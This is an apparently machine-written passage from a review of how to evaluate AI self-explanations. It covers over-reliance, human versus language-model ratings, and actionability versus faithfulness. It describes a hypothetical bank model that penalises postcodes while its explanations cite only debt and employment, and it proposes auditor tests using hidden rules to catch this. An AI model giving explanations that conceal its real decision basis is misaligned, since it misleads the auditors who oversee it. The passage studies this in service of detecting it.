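Highlighting seems less persuasive than written reasons, which isn't always a disadvantage. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public did worse with wrong AI suggestions than with no suggestions, whatever form the suggestions took. Highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. For X-rays, Kayser and colleagues got the best results by combining heatmaps and text, but only when the explanations were good for correct diagnoses and poor for wrong ones. A hospital can't arrange this, because it doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong.

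### Ratings by people and by language models

People's ratings are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study liked written explanations best and heatmaps least. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with explanations but no sources scored 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

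Ratings don't measure faithfulness either. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the AI answered, but for only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts.

Language models can rate explanations much more cheaply than people can, but in Wang and colleagues' study of compressed models, their ratings correlated weakly or negatively with people's. The people agreed with each other fairly well (0.64 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so inconsistent human ratings are unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch. Compression may change explanations only slightly, so language models might agree better with people when explanations differ more.

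The bank should therefore have loan officers rate a sample of explanations. A language model should rate the rest only if its ratings match the officers' ratings about as closely as those match one another. Even then, the ratings would only show which explanations officers like.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. For example, a language model could give a doctor the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to her.

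Evidence about a patient can be correct and relevant even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. The two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study came from a different model than the answers did, but they may still have helped people spot errors.

One objection to testing explanations on users is that an explanation can help one person and mislead another. Suppose a bank's model lowers the scores of applicants from certain postcodes, but its explanations mention only debt and employment. They might improve a loan officer's decisions by reminding her to check applicants' debts. An auditor who reads the same explanations to find out whether the model uses postcodes would wrongly conclude that it doesn't.

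Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that actionability should complement faithfulness, not replace it. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that self-explanations are arguments rather than accounts of how the model decided. An auditor can't use an argument without knowing whether it reflects how the model decided, although a loan officer can.

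The two positions are easier to reconcile if the test specifies whose decision the explanation should improve. Loan officers make decisions about applicants, while auditors make decisions about the model, so good results with loan officers are no evidence that the explanations are safe for auditors. The bank could test auditors separately by preparing several versions of its model, some with a hidden postcode rule, and measuring how often auditors find the rule, and how often they report one that isn't there, with and without the explanations. Explanations that never mention postcodes would do badly on this test, even if they helped the loan officers a great deal.
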